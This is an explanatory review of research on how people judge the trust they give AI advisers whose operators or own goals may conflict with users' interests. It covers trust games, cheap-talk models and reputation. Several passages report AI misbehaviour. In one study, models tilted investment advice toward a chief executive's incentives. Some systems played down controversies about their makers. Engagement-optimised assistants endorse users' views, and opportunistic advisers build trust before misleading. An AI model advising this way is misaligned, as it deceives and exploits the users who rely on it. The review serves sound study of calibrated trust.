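# How people decide how far to trust AI advisers that may serve other interests

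## What it means to trust an adviser with interests of its own

A man who needs a vacuum cleaner describes his flat to a chatbot, which recommends a model. The recommendation may be sound, it may rest on a mistake about the battery, or the company that runs the chatbot may earn a commission on that brand. The wording could be the same in each case, and the man has little else to go on because he has never used any of the machines.

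Psychologists and experimental economists study trust in AI advisers by giving people a recommendation from an AI system, varying how good or how honest the system is, and recording what people do, often with real money at stake. They want to know whether trust depends on how trustworthy the adviser actually is or on something else, such as fluent prose or the label "AI". To find out, they have to separate several things that people treat as the same in everyday talk, beginning with trusting an adviser and using one.

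### Trust and reliance

Most psychologists start from a definition developed in the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Trust therefore requires both exposure to harm and an expectation of good conduct. Without that expectation, only predictability is left. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Everybody knows how he will react, so nobody will risk telling him anything. A chatbot that always recommended the sponsor's product would be predictable in the same way.

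Reliance is what a person does with advice, whether that is following it, ignoring it or handing over the whole decision. People can rely on an adviser they trust little or not at all, which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls "reliance without trust". A customer whose bank has closed its last branch may use the bank's chatbot because nothing else is available. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study, not yet peer-reviewed, whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements about as much in response to either. Other work in the same review found people who said they trusted a system but did not use it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence about reliance, and vice versa.

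Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for how people relate to AI. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argued that real trust requires the trustee to act from goodwill or from a commitment to the relationship, so that a failure can count as a betrayal. In his view, AI systems have neither motive, so people can rely on them but cannot properly trust them, and talk of "trustworthy AI" shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use the systems. Everett and colleagues allow that he may be right about the concept, but point out that this leaves open how people behave. People do treat AI systems as social agents. In one preprint, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". Ryan's objection is also weaker when a company is responsible for the adviser. A bank, for example, has motives and obligations, and it can betray a customer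 through its software as well as its staff.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of reasons for trusting someone to three. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a brilliant analyst may be bad with clients. Benevolence is the wish to do the trustor good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable, so a firm that consistently pursues profit at any cost still lacks integrity in the eyes of most of its customers.

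Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. A senior manager may know the company thoroughly and deal honestly with everyone, yet feel no attachment to a particular junior, who would then hesitate to confess a mistake to him. In the vacuum cleaner example, the error about the battery is a failure of ability. The commission raises doubts about benevolence, and also about integrity if the company has promised a neutral comparison. Everett and colleagues draw a similar line between performance trust and moral trust, and note that a system can be highly capable and deceptive at once. A user who has seen a chatbot get a hundred historical dates right has learned something about its ability, but next to nothing about what it will do when someone stands to gain from the answer.

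Mayer and colleagues also predicted that integrity would matter most early in a relationship, when a newcomer can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence would matter more later, once the two have dealt with each other directly. This probably doesn't carry over to chatbots. A chatbot can be warm and attentive to every user from the first message, so its warmth doesn't show whose interests its advice serves.

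### Opportunism and its sources

Opportunism means serving an interest that conflicts with the user's, by misleading the user or breaking an expectation, when the chance arises. An adviser can have such an interest without acting on it, so the chatbot on commission may still recommend the right machine. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies a stricter standard, borrowed from the law on trustees and others who must act in someone else's interest. Under that standard, a conflict of interest is already a breach of loyalty, even if it causes no harm, because a developer who corrects one piece of biased behaviour still makes the next decision under the same conflict. There are good reasons to hold developers to this standard, but experimenters need the narrower definition to test whether people can tell an adviser that exploits its position from one that does not.

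The conflicting interest most often discussed in AI advisers is that of whoever runs the system. The operator may make money from sales or advertising, and *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. It may also profit from holding users' attention. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* describes an assistant optimised for engagement, which may endorse a judgement that it should question, while the user cannot reliably tell which answers serve him and which serve to keep him talking. The operator also has a reputation to protect, and Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, report that some AI systems play down controversies about their own makers. The law offers users little protection. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), the duty of loyalty that binds many human advisers does not currently cover chatbots,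 so a chatbot could put an advertiser first without the user's knowledge.

The other possible source is the system itself, which may pursue a goal against its instructions. OpenAI's published rules for its models, which Finke and Casper quote, forbid the assistant to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", whether by concealing relevant facts or by selective emphasis. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) documents a partial example. Across 5,757 trials, eight frontier models recommended investments for a fictional company and tilted their advice towards the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to. The tilt came from the models' place in a reporting line and needed no sponsor, but it served a human superior rather than a goal of the models' own.

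Someone who suspects the operator can ask who pays for the service, and a regulator can require the operator to disclose when it gains from a particular choice. But the operator may also be unaware of a goal that has formed inside the AI system, in which case nobody can disclose it.

### The trust game

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced a game that economists use to measure trust without asking people about it. Two strangers each receive $10. One, the trustor, may send any part of their $10 to the other, the trustee, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The trustee then decides how much to return, if anything. They play once and never learn who the other was, so neither reputation nor fear of punishment can explain what they do.

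Suppose the trustor sends an amount *s* and the trustee returns a share *r* of what arrives. The trustor ends up with

10 − *s* + 3*rs*

which exceeds the original 10 only if *r* is greater than one third. If he sends all $10, then $30 arrives, and he needs $10 of it back to break even. What should a well-informed trustor do when he is unsure whom he faces? If he cares only about the expected money, and the trustee will either return half or keep everything, he should send only if the chance of meeting the fair type is above two thirds, since he is then risking $10 for a return of $15. If he believes that all trustees are selfish he should send nothing, because a selfish trustee returns nothing. That is also the standard prediction of game theory for two purely self-interested players.

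People did not play that way. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an entry on the experiment in EconPort's online handbook, reports that 30 of 32 trustors sent something and that the average was $5.16. Of the 28 trustees whose partner had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent. Trustors lost about 50 cents on average, because only about 30 per cent of the tripled money came back, a little less than the third they needed to break even. The experimenters then gave a new group a summary of these results before play. Trustors in that group sent almost the same amount, $5.36 on average. Trustees returned $6.46 on average, so trustors now gained, although the difference in returns was statistically weak. The new trustors could not have known when they chose how much to send that trustees would return more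 than before.

The amount people send in a trust game is an imperfect measure of their trust. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, cite a survey of such experiments that found the return to trusting was around zero, and they note that people who saw the game purely as an investment would keep making bad investments. Some people may send money because they enjoy being kind. Others may hold back because of betrayal aversion, a reluctance to take a risk when someone they trusted would cause the loss, even though they would accept the same odds from chance.

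The game also differs from advice in ways that matter for AI. Any trustee can hand money back, so the trustor only has to judge whether the trustee will act well, not whether the trustee is able to. The trustor also learns the result at once, whereas the buyer of the vacuum cleaner may never find out that a better one was available. In some recent versions a program plays the trustee, and its motives are unclear. Everett and colleagues caution that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do.

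### Calibration

The loss in the first trust game came from sending slightly too much to people who returned slightly too little. The senders' trust was poorly calibrated. Calibration is the match between how far a person relies on an adviser and how far the adviser deserves it. Poor calibration can lead to overreliance, which is following wrong advice, or underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

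Take an adviser that is right in 70 cases out of 100, and two users who each follow it 85 times.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 60 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Wrong advice followed | 25 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Times followed in all | 85 | 85 |
| Underreliance | 10/70 (14%) | 0/70 (0%) |
| Overreliance | 25/30 (83%) | 15/30 (50%) |

The bank or shop that runs the adviser would see the same 85 per cent acceptance rate for both. Yet B is much better at telling good advice from bad. If every case offers just two options, so that rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, B is right 85 times and A only 65 times. A would have been right 70 times by always following the adviser. Usage figures cannot show calibration because they don't record whether the advice people took was right.

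A high rate of overreliance proves poor judgement only if the user had some usable sign that the advice was bad. Suppose a user knows that her adviser is right 70 per cent of the time but cannot tell when it is wrong, and her own guesses are right less often. Her best policy is to follow it every time. Her overreliance is then 100 per cent, because she follows all the bad advice, but she has made no mistake that she could have avoided.

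Researchers measure reliance on advice in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that roughly half used the table's method, which counts how often people ended up following right and wrong advice. But a user who follows wrong advice may already have held that opinion, in which case the advice changed nothing. Most of the other studies therefore record an answer before and after the advice, and count only the cases where the user and the adviser at first disagreed. The rates depend heavily on which cases are counted. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that quiz teams missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities for help from an AI, and that wrong advice misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started out right. These rates cannot be compared with the much higher 83 per cent in the table, because the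 quiz study takes the team's first answer into account, while the table's method depends only on whether the advice was right. The rate at which quiz teams gave up a correct answer rose above 10 per cent when two AI systems agreed on a wrong one.

All of these measures assume that somebody can say which advice was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that in many real decisions nobody can. They imagine a hiker whose AI tool correctly names the shorter of two paths. She takes it, finds no shelter from a storm, slips and is hurt. The advice was accurate but answered the wrong question. They add that an AI system may change what its user wants, and with it the standard for judging the advice. They accept calibration for well-defined problems, and their objection does not invalidate experiments that fix a right answer beforehand, but it does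 show a limit of those experiments. A seller's chatbot could persuade the man with the small flat that he wants a more powerful machine, then find him the best one, and still pass a test of accuracy.

Economists who run such experiments now focus on calibration. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a selective survey of experiments from 2020 to 2026, rejects both older generalisations, that people shun algorithms and that they defer to them. He describes trust in AI as "calibrated reliance under informational and institutional constraints", and argues that researchers cannot infer it from use alone. In experiments by Hüholt and Szech, with real donations at stake, participants delegated moral choices to an AI more often than to another person, apparently because it let them shift responsibility, so their heavy use is weak evidence of trust. Ivanova-Stenzel found that participants underused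 superior human agents as well as superior AI agents, which looks more like a wish to keep control than distrust of machines. Irlenbusch adds that some refusals are a matter of principle, and that experimenters should not count them as errors.

He sorts the evidence under privacy, transparency, accountability, fairness and efficiency. He has no separate heading for advisers that work for someone else, though he warns that the fluency of language models can obscure "institutional interests". With such advisers, the hard part of calibration is working out how accurate they are, which the table simply gave as 70 right answers in 100. An adviser with something to gain may be reliable on every question except the ones where its operator makes money, and a user who has learned its average record will then trust it too much on those questions.

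## How much an adviser with its own interests should be believed

A customer who knows that her bank's chatbot leans towards riskier investments can still learn something from it. Economists have worked out how much she can learn, first when the adviser's bias is known, and then when its motives are uncertain and its conduct is hard to check. Their models give a standard for judging what people do in experiments.

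### When the user knows the bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. Suppose the customer must decide what fraction of her savings to put into the stock market. The right fraction for her, which economists call the state, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Only the chatbot has access to the state. It sends her a message, and she picks a fraction. Her loss is the square of the distance between her choice and the state. The bank earns more when she invests more, so the chatbot's ideal choice is higher than hers by a fixed amount *b*, and she knows *b*. Economists call this cheap talk, because she cannot verify the messages and they affect the outcome only through her choice.

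If *b* = 0.1 and the customer believed every number she was given, a chatbot that saw 0.4 would say 0.5, and she would make the choice the bank wanted. If she learned to subtract 0.1, the chatbot would say 0.6. However she interprets precise numbers, the chatbot gains by sending one that she will take to mean a slightly higher state than the one it saw.

Vague messages can be credible, because a chatbot that can only say "low" or "high" cannot exaggerate by a little. Suppose "low" means that the state is below some line *t*. On hearing "low", the customer does best to choose the middle of that range, *t*/2, and on hearing "high" she does best to choose (1 + *t*)/2. A chatbot that sees a state exactly on the line would like her to choose *t* + *b*. The messages are stable only if that wish lies halfway between her two choices, so that the chatbot has no reason to prefer either word:

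*t* + *b* = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], which gives *t* = ½ − 2*b*

With *b* = 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" falls at 0.3, and the customer invests 0.15 if the chatbot says "low" or 0.65 if it says "high". A chatbot that sees 0.25 would like her to invest 0.35. Its only available exaggeration, "high", would make her invest 0.30 more than that, while "low" makes her invest 0.20 less, so it says "low", which is true.

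"Low" is more informative than "high" because it narrows the state to a range of 0.3, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7. The customer can therefore act more precisely on advice that goes against the bank's interest.

At *b* = 0.25 the line falls at 0. If the customer drew it anywhere above 0, a chatbot that saw a state just below the line would still prefer to say "high". She therefore learns nothing from either word, and should ignore the chatbot and invest 0.5. The same holds for any larger bias. Small enough biases allow more than two messages. Each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, and *N* messages are possible only if *N*(*N* − 1) is less than 1/(2*b*).

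| Bias *b* | Most messages that can be credible | Customer's average squared error, as a share of the error if she ignored the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 16% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 32% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 42% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 100% |

These figures are the best the two can reach, and they may do worse. Sobel (2007) notes in *Signaling Games* that a "babbling" outcome is always possible, even when the two sides want the same thing. If the customer ignores every message, the chatbot has no reason to choose its words carefully, and if its words are random, she is right to ignore them. The main result has held up, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof and supplied a correct one.

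Scepticism can also leave the customer worse off in this model. With *b* = 0.1 and two messages, her average squared error is 0.031. If she let the chatbot choose for her, it would invest 0.1 too much every time, and her average squared error would be only 0.01. Handing over the decision gives a smaller error than careful scepticism for any bias up to about 0.29, at which point it is no better than ignoring the chatbot. But she has to hand it over completely, because if she can still change the decision to correct for the bias, the chatbot has a reason to exaggerate again. So a user who follows a biased adviser without question is not necessarily making a mistake if the bias is small.

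### Language models in the adviser's place

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models advise as the theory predicts. Eight models played the adviser in this game. Four were older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other four, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Each prompt stated the true value, the bias (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12) and the payoffs, and asked for one short message. One version of the prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stressed honesty. Including later additions, the study collected 39,569 messages. A statistical program played the customer and learned how to interpret each model's messages from pairs of messages and true values.

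The models gave precise reports rather than vague ones, typically stating the true value plus their bias. For example, a model with a bias of 0.12 that saw 0.40 would say 0.52. With no bias they reported the exact truth, and at a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports fell within 0.002 of the true value plus the bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues also scored how much the messages revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The average was 0.96 at the smallest positive bias and 0.82 at the largest, compared with theoretical maximums of 0.53 and 0.18. These averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B because it broke the format rules in 16 per cent of its messages. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

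Readers will be wrong by exactly the amount of the bias if they don't know it exists, but if they know its size they can subtract it and recover the truth. If they followed the theory and treated 0.52 as only a vague "high", they would lose most of the information in the message. These models did not play strategically, and the theory's scepticism is the right response to an adviser that does.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which human advisers revealed less as interests diverged, but often still more than the theory predicts. Sobel's survey cites experiments in which some people were reluctant to lie even when lying would have benefited them.

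The earlier results do not show that the models are honest by nature or unable to play the game. In a further test, the prompt told them how many ranges the theoretical solution has. The reasoning models then stated a correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have remembered the formula from their training data. When the prompt gave an impossible number of ranges, only Gemini 3.5 Flash still regularly stated a correct range, in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages.

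Being precise was also the better strategy for the models in this experiment. The program had learned to undo each model's exaggeration, so a model with a bias of 0.12 had an average loss of 0.0144 when it sent a precise message, compared with 0.0496 under the theoretical solution. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore say that their results do not show what the models would do when vagueness is the better strategy. The prompt also stated the bias outright. A company could instead give a chatbot an interest by training it to increase sales, and the resulting distortion may be much harder to undo than a constant added to a number.

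### What a good record proves

A user often doesn't know whether her adviser has a conflicting interest, and has to judge from its past behavior. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this problem. One party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. Even an adviser with bad motives then has a reason to give accurate and valuable advice, because doing so builds a reputation. At some point, the adviser may gain more by using that reputation to mislead.

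Suppose a user is 80 per cent sure that her adviser is honest, and otherwise believes it to be an opportunist. She then sees ten rounds of good advice. What she should conclude depends on what an opportunist would have done in those rounds. If it would have cheated in 20 per cent of them, at random, its chance of getting through all ten without cheating is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 0.107. An honest adviser gets through them for certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the adviser is honest is now

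0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.107) ≈ 0.97

If an opportunist would have imitated an honest adviser perfectly while the stakes were small, it too is certain to get through all ten rounds. The probability that the adviser is honest is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.8, the same as before the first round. The user therefore learns nothing about the adviser's motives from ten good rounds, and would learn nothing from a hundred.

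The difference matters when she faces a large decision. Suppose following honest advice would earn her $1,000, following an opportunist's would cost her $10,000, and an opportunist would certainly cheat this time. She should follow the advice only if the chance that the adviser is honest is above 10 in 11, or about 91 per cent. At 97 per cent, following it gains her about $710 on average, while at 80 per cent it loses her $1,200. She has seen the same ten rounds in both cases, so whether she should trust the adviser depends on something she cannot learn from the record.

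A customer can estimate when an opportunistic bank would mislead her. If the bank expects to earn $5 from each of 40 further conversations with her while she trusts it, her trust is worth $200 to the bank. It would not risk losing her for a bad recommendation that brings in an extra $50, but it would for one that brings in $2,000. In the last conversation before she moves her account, even a small gain could tempt the bank, since it has no future business with her to protect. A good record is therefore better evidence about the next decision if the bank faced similar temptations in earlier ones.

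The wish to keep a reputation protects users in the meantime, because an opportunist's advice is as good as an honest adviser's while it imitates one. In *Fool Me Once*, an experiment on joint investments, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) found that human leaders gave up some profitable advice to protect their credibility. But Sobel warns in his survey that a concern for reputation can make messages either more or less informative, depending on the setting.

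### When to stop checking

So far the user has learned the quality of each round's advice without effort. In practice she has to compare prices, read the terms or ask someone else, and at some point she may reasonably stop checking. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models that choice with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round both sides either cooperate or defect. For a sales chatbot, cooperating means recommending what fits the customer's stated preferences, and defecting means pushing an expensive extra. For the customer, cooperating means continuing to use the chatbot. Each side earns 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1.

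The classic strategy for this game is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. It requires checking that move every round, and Han and colleagues deducted 0.25 points for each check. They compared it with a strategy that begins as tit-for-tat, but once the other side's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, cooperates without checking except in a random quarter of the rounds. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat.

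Over 50 rounds with a reliable partner, a player using tit-for-tat earns 50 points and spends 12.5 of them on checking, while a player using the trusting strategy spends about 3.7. Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 players who tended to copy whoever was doing well. The trusting strategy was the most common when checking cost between 0 and about 0.3 points. Tit-for-tat also did well when checking was free, but it declined quickly as the cost rose. When the cost was very high, players who always defected took over.

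Han and colleagues included an opportunist that exploits the trusting strategy by cooperating until it has earned trust and then defecting in every round. If the user checks a quarter of the rounds at random, the opportunist defects for about four rounds on average, including the one in which it is caught, and she loses about 4 points. She earned only 3 points from the cooperative rounds before that, minus the points deducted for checking them. If she checks one round in 20, the opportunist can exploit her for about 18 of the remaining 47 rounds. In the simulations, players who checked too seldom did poorly, and when checks took a moderate number of points, these opportunists became the most common type. It was best to check some rounds but not all, unless checks took no points.

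The stakes and the length of the relationship also mattered. When interactions lasted about 20 rounds and every payoff was a thousand times larger, the patient opportunists dominated and the trusting strategy almost disappeared. The trusting strategy returned in longer relationships, because many rounds of cooperation made up for the few in which it was exploited. The result for short, high-stakes relationships is bad news for financial advice, where a person may make only a few very large decisions.

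Han and colleagues assume that the opportunist knows exactly when trust begins, which they describe as a worst case for the trusting player. They suggest that a real opportunist might have to use resources to find this out, and that users should not make it easy. But the company behind a chatbot may be able to see easily when a customer stops asking for alternatives.

Their model also gives every round of a relationship the same stakes, so checking at random makes sense. But if an opportunist can wait for the most profitable round, the user should save her checks for the rounds where the adviser would gain most by cheating. In the example of the $10,000 loss, a conclusive second opinion would be worth up to about $260 to a user who was 97 per cent sure of her adviser. It would be worth up to $800 to one who was 80 per cent sure, because she should not follow the advice without it.

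### What real users don't know

Real users seldom know *b*. If the man who needs a vacuum cleaner thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be neutral or to add 0.1 to its estimate of the power he needs, the best he can do is subtract 0.05, and he will be wrong by 0.05 either way. Disclosure of a commission would tell him that *b* is above zero, but usually not how large it is. People may also not use what a disclosure tells them, a possibility that experiments with disclosed interests have tested directly.

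He may also be wrong about what kind of interest the chatbot has. In the model, a chatbot that sees a low state would not want the customer to invest everything, so their interests still partly overlap. A seller who gains from every sale, and gains most from expensive ones, would like the buyer to spend more whatever his needs are. Sobel shows that cheap talk then conveys nothing. Even such a seller can be believed on some questions, though. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) gives an example in which the seller earns the same on two products and the buyer will take one or neither. The seller cannot credibly claim that either is excellent, but it can credibly say which is better, because it has nothing to gain from lying about that. This raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and both sides benefit. The man could therefore believe the chatbot when it compares two machines that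 he knows pay it the same commission, but he should doubt it when it tells him that he needs a new one.

Users can verify some advice, so it isn't cheap talk. If sellers can prove their claims and cannot lie, the seller of the best product has good reason to show its evidence. The seller of the second-best product then has to do the same to avoid being taken for something worse, and so on, until buyers treat silence as a bad sign. Sobel traces this argument to Grossman and Milgrom. It gives users a reason to ask a chatbot for figures they can look up, such as battery life and price, and to be suspicious if it leaves one out. The argument assumes that buyers agree on what counts as better and notice what is missing.

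The models assume that users reason about the adviser's reasoning, which is a lot to expect. Sobel wrote in 2007 that experiments had already found people to be less sophisticated than this. *The Economics of Advice* (2011), a model written to guide the regulation of retail finance, drops the assumption and treats the investor's strategic sophistication as uncertain. An adviser has more to gain from lying when a customer might take its advice at face value than when it knows that every customer will discount what it says.

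Track records are weaker evidence in practice than in the worked example, because users miss much of the cheating. Suppose the opportunist still cheats in 20 per cent of rounds, but the user notices only one case in four. Ten rounds with no visible problem raise her confidence from 80 per cent to 87, instead of 97. If she could never detect the cheating, as with a vacuum cleaner that works well enough but cost too much, her confidence would stay at 80.

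The track record also has to belong to the same adviser. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot, or change how it makes money from the chatbot, without changing its name or manner. A user who got good advice from ChatGPT for a year before OpenAI began testing advertisements there had learned how it behaved without advertisers.

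## Trust at first encounter with an AI said to serve itself

Someone who meets an adviser for the first time has no track record to judge it by. She can go only by what other people tell her about its motives, how it talks, and what she already believes about AI. Experimenters have varied each of these in games where people entrust small sums of money to an AI system.

### A partner or an opponent

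In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) had 400 people in the United States play one round of the trust game, starting with 10 tokens each. Participants first picked one of eight players, labelled A to H, and then read one of eight short profiles. The profile described the other player as a human or an AI agent, and as either a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" or an "opponent" who wants the best for itself. It also rated the player's skill in the game at 1 or 10 out of 10.

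| Profile | Average sent to a human | Average sent to an AI agent | Best amount to send if the profile is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner, wants the best for you | 6.31 | 6.32 | 10 |
| Opponent, wants the best for itself | 4.85 | 3.47 | 0 |

The last column is based on a literal reading of the profiles. A player who wanted the best for the participant would return everything, so the participant should send all 10 tokens. A purely selfish player would return nothing, so the participant should send none. Participants did send more to well-meaning players than to selfish ones, but the gap was only 2.85 tokens when the other player was an AI and 1.46 when it was a human. By this standard, they treated the selfish AI more sensibly than the selfish human, to whom they sent almost half their tokens.

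There was some reason to send money to the selfish human, though. Most strangers look after their own interests, and in the original trust game recipients still returned about 30 per cent of the tripled money. The profile therefore told participants little about a human that they didn't already assume, but it would have told them much more about an AI if they had supposed that AI systems have no interests at all. Every version of the experiment stated a motive, so it cannot show whether the bad description lowered trust in the AI or the good one raised it.

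Samson and Zaleskiewicz's results did not match their prediction that motives would matter more for human players and skill more for AI players. Skill had a small effect, with highly skilled players receiving 5.56 tokens and unskilled ones 4.89, and this effect did not differ significantly between humans and AI. The trust game requires very little skill, since anyone can hand money back.

They suggest that people trust the selfish AI less because they fear machines with their own goals, which might in the extreme turn against humanity. They did not measure that fear, and generosity could also explain the results. Sending money to a well-meaning partner is an investment, because the partner will return it, while sending money to a selfish opponent is closer to making a gift. People may be more willing to give money to a person than to a program that has no use for it. That would produce equal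 amounts in the first row of the table and a gap in the second, even if people had no special fear of AI.

The word "opponent" makes the result harder to interpret because it suggests a contest, in which giving money to the other side is a bad move. The profiles changed the word and the motive together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. "AI opponent" may also remind people of chess programs that beat every human player, an association that an ordinary human opponent doesn't have.

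The evidence that people penalise selfish AI players more than selfish humans is also fairly weak. The p-value for the stronger effect of motive on AI players was .04, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about four times in a hundred. The overall preference for humans and the effect of skill had the same p-value. The extra effect of motive for AI was 1.39 tokens, and the published standard errors imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 2.7, so the true difference could be negligible or about twice the estimate. The evidence for an effect of motive across both kinds of player together is much stronger, with a p-value below .001.

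A token was worth one penny, so the extra amount participants withheld from the selfish AI was less than a penny and a half. With so little money at stake, people can act on a dislike of AI, or a liking for people, that they might set aside if their savings were at risk.

Samson and Zaleskiewicz review other experiments with mixed results on whether people initially trust AI less than humans when the task depends on skill. Zhang and colleagues found that people solving a chess puzzle trusted AI teammates more than human ones. Langer and colleagues found lower initial trust in an automated system for screening job applicants than in a human screener, although participants did not rely on it less. The penalty does not appear in every trust game either. Players in one twenty-round version initially trusted human and AI partners equally.

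A company whose chatbot has a conflicting interest will say that the chatbot wants the best for the customer, not that it is an opponent. In this experiment, that description was enough to remove the gap between human and AI. Participants had some reason to believe it, because the researchers who gave it had nothing to gain. A bank could say the same thing whether or not it was true. Samson and Zaleskiewicz advise designers to make users perceive a closer match between the system's interests and their own, which they expect to increase trust. But if trust depends on what users perceive, it would increase even if the match were not real.

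### A friendly manner and a selfish goal

Users also form an impression of a chatbot from how it talks. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a humanlike manner makes people trust an AI with money. They recruited 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Participants chatted for four or five minutes, in their own language, with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. All of them knew it was an AI.

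The researchers varied the chatbot in two ways. Some participants chatted with a version that had a human emoji and a name ("Alex" in English), wrote informally and replied at uneven speeds. Others chatted with a version that had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral style. Separately, they made the chatbot either warm, with follow-up questions about the user, or strictly factual. Each participant then played one round of the trust game with the AI, starting with 100 points worth 2.5 US cents each.

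The instructions gave no clear standard for how much a well-informed player should send. The researchers told participants that the AI, like them, was motivated to maximise its points, and that nobody knew how it would decide what to return. Anyone who took the first statement literally should have sent nothing. But the instructions also included a worked example in which the player sent 40 points, the AI returned half of the 120 it received, and the player made a profit of 20. If participants took this as a hint of what the AI would do, they should have sent everything.

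The warmest and most humanlike version scored 0.39 points higher than the plainest one on a five-point scale of humanlikeness, and people wrote more to it. But they did not entrust it with more money, and the difference between the two versions was almost exactly zero (p = .97). With about 600 people in each group, the result rules out an effect larger than roughly a ninth of a standard deviation. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues publish the amounts sent only as a chart, so an exact comparison with the American experiment isn't possible.

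The researchers suggest that the friendlier design failed to increase trust because it did not change what people thought of the AI's competence or of whether it shared their goals. Ratings of its competence and intelligence did stay the same. A simpler explanation may be that everyone had just read that the AI was trying to earn points for itself, and a few minutes of pleasant talk about food may have done little to offset that. Testing this would require a version of the game with an AI described as well-meaning, which the study did not include.

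The countries differed mostly in their questionnaire answers. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, and Japanese participants reported less trust in the version that looked and wrote like a person but stuck to facts. These comparisons were exploratory. Comparing three versions with the plainest one, in six countries and on three questions about trust, makes 54 tests, of which two or three would be expected to be significant by chance alone. The team wrote its analysis plan beforehand but never formally registered it because of an upload problem. In Egypt, India and Japan, people did not rate the most humanlike version as significantly more humanlike than the plainest, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of humanlikeness there.

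In an earlier survey by the same team, 1,100 people in ten countries had a similar chat with a chatbot. When asked in a questionnaire, 78 per cent rated it as empathetic. But when they explained in their own words why it had or had not seemed human, 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation, and fewer than one in 200 mentioned warmth. Fluency therefore contributes a good deal to how human a chatbot seems. In the later experiment, people who found the chatbot more humanlike also tended to trust it more, but this may only be because trusting people give higher ratings in general.

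### When ChatGPT decides for another person

In many real encounters nobody states a motive, and the user knows only that an AI is involved. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) studied how people react to that knowledge alone. In the main experiment, 2,905 people played five games in which an early version of ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of another participant, who kept the winnings. When the use of ChatGPT was disclosed, players made each decision twice, once in case a human was deciding on the other side and once in case ChatGPT was.

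In the trust game, the sender could keep 2 units of money or send them to the other player, who then received 6. In the stag hunt, both players got 8 if they both cooperated. A player who cooperated alone got 1, and one who refused got 4 or 5. In the coordination game, two players tried to pick the same planet from a list of five. In the ultimatum game, one player offered the other a share of 10 units, which the other could accept or reject.

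| Decision | Facing a human | Facing ChatGPT | How ChatGPT itself played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% | Returned little |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% | Always cooperated |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% | Always cooperated |
| Picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% | Rarely picked it |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 | Accepted lower offers than people did |

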